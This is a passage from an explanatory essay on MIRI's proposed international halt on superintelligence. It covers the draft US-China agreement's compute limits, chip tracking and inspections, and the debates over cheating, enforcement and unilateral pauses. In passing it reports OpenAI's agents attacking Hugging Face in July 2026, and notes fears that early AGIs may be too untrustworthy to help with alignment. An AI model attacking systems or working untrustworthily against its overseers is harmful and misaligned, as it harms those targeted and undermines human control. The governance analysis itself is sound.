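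By 2026, some people who wanted a halt thought MIRI's technical pessimism was making one harder to achieve. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), one participant argued that a treaty is much more likely if technical experts support it. Many experts agreed that AI might cause a catastrophe, but MIRI still had to convince them that an indefinite halt was better than trying hard to align AI. The participant thought MIRI was losing that argument because Yudkowsky rejected every technical approach for reasons that outsiders could not examine. Another participant recalled that anyone who relied on MIRI's writings in 2018 would have made bad predictions about how AI would develop, because those writings had seemed to describe an AI that improved itself within days or months before anything similar existed.

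Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Christiano had made mistakes too, including a lost bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of them said that few concrete proposals for aligning a superintelligence were free of known catastrophic flaws, and that Anthropic's own reports were less reassuring about its models as the models became more capable. If these defenders are right, MIRI was correct that alignment was not ready, even if it was wrong about how AI would arrive. But that mistake is still a reason to be less sure of MIRI's forecast that humans can't solve alignment without first becoming smarter. Experts who accept the danger can reasonably ask MIRI for more evidence for that forecast.

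## What does the call for a halt keep from the 2017 picture, and what does it replace?

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took MIRI's demand for a halt to the general public in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth, whoever builds it. Artificial superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, whereas the AGI of the 2017 strategy needed only to match the breadth of human abilities. If they are right, careful developers gain little by stopping while careless ones continue, so the halt has to cover everyone.

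A year later, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) called everyone's death the "most likely outcome", which is slightly more cautious than the book's title. He added that a weaker view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% risk of human extinction, had become mainstream among AI researchers.

MIRI's policy requires only the weaker view. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, argues that no government would accept a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything.

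### Stop now, or be able to stop later

MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI only until people understand the technology far better and can keep it away from reckless or malicious users. In its January 2024 update, MIRI wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

If governments won't agree to that yet, MIRI asks for an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. Governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are and be able to turn them off. Scher and colleagues suggest that they start tracking chips, set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and fund research on chips that can report their location and what they are doing. They cite an estimate that secure versions of such chips would take two to five years to develop,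 though cruder ones might be ready in months, so governments would have to start work well before they needed the switch.

An off switch is easier to accept than a halt because no company has to stop training today. But somebody has to decide when to use it, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a new system will become dangerous. If developers have already trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as prevent further training. Even a clear warning may not prompt governments to act. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, industry leaders called for slower progress, but governments did not impose a halt.

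### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote a complete example agreement with 15 articles. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. An Executive Council, at first only those two countries, would make the main decisions by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips, inspect sites and update the limits.

The limits on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to produce the model.

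| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
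| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the ban starts at less than a tenth of that. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore carry on as before, and a small laboratory would find it impractical to break the ban with unmonitored chips. People could also keep using the AI systems they already have.

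The draft would also ban research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, designing more efficient AI chips, and spreading a training run across many small sites. Research on AI for a particular purpose, such as finding drugs, could continue.

Countries would have 120 days to register their large clusters and move them into facilities open to inspection. Big data centres could usually stay where they are, under the same owners. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operators had described it truthfully. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Factories would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track their output.

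Countries would first enforce the agreement through sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of a state or group trying to build superintelligence. The attacking member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, stop once the danger had ended, and take no territory. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

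The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and broadly agree about which methods work. They also want strong controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They leave the details open. One reader complained that the agreement has no real exit plan, and another replied that its governing body could change the rules as people learned more. The governing body does have that power, but a body that needs consensus to relax a limit could leave it in place long after most experts thought it safe to proceed.

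### From a careful project to an international coalition

The halt serves the same purpose as steps 1 to 3 of the 2017 strategy. Humanity still has to end the acute risk period, use a stable period to think, and only then settle its long-run future. Most of the changes are in who does this and how.

| Problem | Answer in 2017 | Answer in the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first? | One operationally adequate project | The United States and China |
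| What stops everyone else? | A technology that an AGI helps develop | Limits on chips, training and research |
| What keeps dangerous ideas from spreading? | Secrecy inside the project | Inspections, plus a worldwide ban on some research |
| What has to go right technically? | Developers align a minimal AGI | Inspectors find the chips and can tell what they are doing |
| Who can veto later uses of powerful AI? | Whoever commands the first AGI | Each member of the Executive Council |
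| When does the work on alignment happen? | Partly before the danger ends | Mostly after it |

The most important change is that MIRI's plan no longer requires aligning a minimal AGI powerful enough to stop every rival, which nobody knows how to do. It relies instead on governments to count machines, inspect factories and punish smugglers, using methods they already have. The plan therefore depends on governments cooperating, whereas the careful project in the 2017 strategy was supposed to succeed without their cooperation.

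The call for a halt keeps secrecy but changes its role. In 2017, Yudkowsky wanted one project to hide its discoveries from everyone else. Under the proposed agreement, developers would have to show inspectors their code and training data, but they could not publish or teach prohibited research. Scher and colleagues compare this with American law on nuclear weapons, which makes some information secret as soon as anyone creates it. The agreement would therefore require the whole field to keep some research closed, which Yudkowsky had found it hard to get a single company to do.

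In the 2017 picture, a careful project needed a lead of a year or two to align its AGI before a rival caught up. Under a halt, the members of a coalition don't need a lead over one another, but they need enough warning to stop a violator before it succeeds. If a member government seized a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could carry out 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. It might still need new methods to reach superintelligence, but the other members would have much less time to react than MIRI wanted for its careful project.

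The call for a halt leaves open whom to trust with an AGI project afterward. In 2017, Yudkowsky called a single global project "unrealistic" partly because he expected politicians like Trump or Putin, or the UN Security Council, to control it. He feared that if such a project aligned its AGI, the result could be suffering on an astronomical scale. The globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues imagine after the halt would probably answer to the American and Chinese governments. A long halt would give people time to set up something better, but the agreement does not guarantee that they would.

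Yudkowsky and Soares would like people to use some of the time gained from a halt to make themselves smarter. MIRI has noted that this would also spare regulators the difficult job of deciding when AI had become safe to build, because it is much easier to tell whether an enhancement has worked.

### Is a treaty an act that people can do without superintelligence?

In his September 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky explained why the first AGI would have to save the world. If people could do it without superintelligence, he said, there would be no need to wait for AGI, but as far as he knew "no such human-doable act apparently exists". Less than two years later he called for a worldwide ban, which governments could carry out with lawyers, inspectors and soldiers.

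The reversal is smaller than it looks, because Yudkowsky had already considered stopping AI by political means in 2021 but thought the real world would never agree to it. By "human-doable", he apparently meant something people were at all likely to do, not just something within their power. MIRI later changed its mind about how governments might behave.

Yudkowsky had also thought that an agreement would only postpone disaster unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Scher and colleagues tried to meet that condition by proposing an agreement that would restrict research on chips and training methods as well as the size of training runs, and would allow members to act against countries that refuse to join.

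Whether this makes the treaty a pivotal act depends on how long it lasts. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) claims only that the agreement would buy the world "breathing room". As long as large numbers of AI chips exist, a major government could leave the agreement and resume the race, so the acute risk period would be under control but not entirely over. But Yudkowsky was willing to count melting the world's GPUs as a pivotal act, and that would have had the same weakness unless someone also stopped people from building new ones.

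A halt that held for 30 years could give people enough time to solve alignment or become much smarter. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. At 5% a year, that chance would be about 21%. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty giving people only five more years might still reduce the risk a great deal. But it would be a pivotal act only if people solved alignment or became much smarter in that time.

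### Better methods and cheaper chips

A limit on computing power becomes less useful as people learn to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a little over four years after the agreement began, a developer could do with 10²² operations what took 10²⁴ at the start. The developer could run those operations on sixteen H100s in a week without anybody's approval. After a few more years, governments might have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

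This is why they want to restrict research, although they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. If a ban slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.3 a year, the same hundredfold gain would take about 17.5 years. The technical body would still have to lower the limits from time to time, but it would have much longer to do so.

Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because relatively few people do the work it covers. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But progress can come suddenly, or from people who aren't being monitored. The transformer alone may have been worth about two years of ordinary progress. A few researchers with ordinary computers might also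 find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would not survive this.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. One reason was that existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so people could safely go on running them. That reason has weakened because companies now use their models to help build the next ones, which is the use that Amodei wants to delay. Inspectors would therefore have to check what people ask existing models to do, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder than spotting a large training run. They also accept that nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. People could still use GLM-5.3 to build cyberattacks during a halt, for example.

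### Countries that cheat or refuse

A large data centre is hard to hide. One with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a big building, its own electrical substation and a lot of waste heat, all of which satellites can see. The supply chain is also narrow, since TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues think sales records, spies and whistleblowers could find most of the rest. They would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

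But they also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret cluster of 10,000 could reach 10²⁶ operations in about four months. If the government split the same chips among a hundred buildings, satellites would be much less likely to find them, but training would be slower and more difficult.

Under the draft, China can ask for a challenge inspection at short notice if it suspects a secret American data centre, but the Executive Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States could refuse. Each of the two countries that matter most could block inspections of its own hidden sites, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues expected both countries to insist on independent intelligence anyway. Excluding the suspected country from the vote would make inspections harder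 to block, but it might make both governments less willing to sign.

Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese pressure to bring in nearly all the countries that refuse to join. Only members could buy AI chips, which gives other governments a practical reason to sign. Because China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, the drafters suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it has not joined but whose inspections it accepts.

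The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest precedent for a halt. It has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world survived those failures, but in MIRI's view it would not survive a single superintelligence, so a halt would have to be more reliable than the NPT has been.

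### War and oppression

The enforcement clause could cause the wars it is supposed to prevent. Members would promise not to retaliate when another member carried out a justified attack, but non-members would make no such promise. Governments could also use a false accusation as an excuse to destroy a rival's industry. The Executive Council would review each attack only after it had happened.

Scher and colleagues answer that governments that understood the danger might attack anyway. They think clear rules would make such attacks rarer and more limited, because everyone would know in advance what would provoke one. They point to past attempts to stop nuclear programmes, such as the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Abecassis, one of the drafters, prefers to describe the agreement as a defensive military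 coalition, like those former enemies have formed against a common threat.

These precedents are reasonable evidence that powerful countries will use force against a weaker one's weapons programme. They are much less relevant if the violator is the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, so neither could safely bomb the other's data centres. The consensus rule also lets each veto any formal finding against itself. Between these two countries, the agreement would depend mostly on each government's belief that superintelligence would kill its own people too. Neither would have much reason to cheat while both believed that, but if one stopped believing it, the threat of force might not be enough to deter it.

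Critics also fear that governments would use the inspections to control their own citizens. Officials would track researchers' jobs, decide which ideas people may publish and punish those who disobey. Scher and colleagues admit the risk, but think an uncontrolled race is more likely to end in tyranny. If somebody aligned a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is 50 years away would be accepting decades of surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that might never come. The proposed safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and international oversight, matter more to that person.

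### What if the halt fails?

A failed halt could leave the world worse off than no halt. If a careful developer who is six months ahead stops completely, while a less careful one secretly continues at half its former speed, the lead is gone after a year. Governments would then trust one another less, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and restarting their own. Hassabis's worry that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, until many more people could build dangerous AI, applies here too. The ban on designing better AI chips partly addresses this worry, but only while governments enforce it.

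MIRI's reply, which follows from its pessimism about alignment, is that a lead is valuable only if the leader knows what to do with it, and MIRI doesn't think anyone does. Losing the lead would be much more serious for someone who thinks a careful company could make good use of six months.

The risk is greatest when one company or country stops alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is one of their reasons for wanting a global agreement. In autumn 2026 some campaigners nevertheless urged companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a strategy known as SURA. The writer Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause, objected to making this the main demand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that people helping to build something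 that might kill everyone should normally just stop, and that the two sides differed less in practice than they seemed to.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed a version of the unilateral pause that limits the damage to the company. The company would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start training again if its rivals did not follow. If it waited two months and no rival joined, it would lose up to two months of its lead but gain two extra months of alignment work. Irving admitted that the plan is hard to carry out, because the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause is persuading anyone. A rival could also keep it waiting with vague assurances.

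### Where the proposal stood in late 2026

The idea of a halt has become much better known. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that the original book was an immediate bestseller and was praised by people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Congressman Brad Sherman held it up in the chamber in January. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

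Governments had not adopted the plan. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished their agreement in July, in the IASEAI conference proceedings, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. MIRI's *Summary* therefore describes a gradual route. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then warn each other before large training runs. After that, they would negotiate binding limits while testing inspection methods together. MIRI argues that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis. Each early step would also be useful as part of an off switch, even if the halt never came.

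In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Reason* objected that it would criminalise existing AI. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. An American ban would be the strongest sign yet that a government took MIRI's argument seriously, but unless other countries joined, development could continue there.

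The same month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) called for an immediate ban and wrote that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

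Amodei shares some of MIRI's fears but opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment work, but MIRI's leaders expect that work to take far longer. They also think AI companies can't safely rely on their own models to do it, because early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help.

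The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a halt that covers only democracies, but weaker against MIRI's draft, which would not take effect without China. Amodei could still reply that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat. Nobody can settle that by argument alone, but the two governments could learn a good deal about it by trying the early steps, such as telling each other about their most powerful AI systems, before either had to stop anything.
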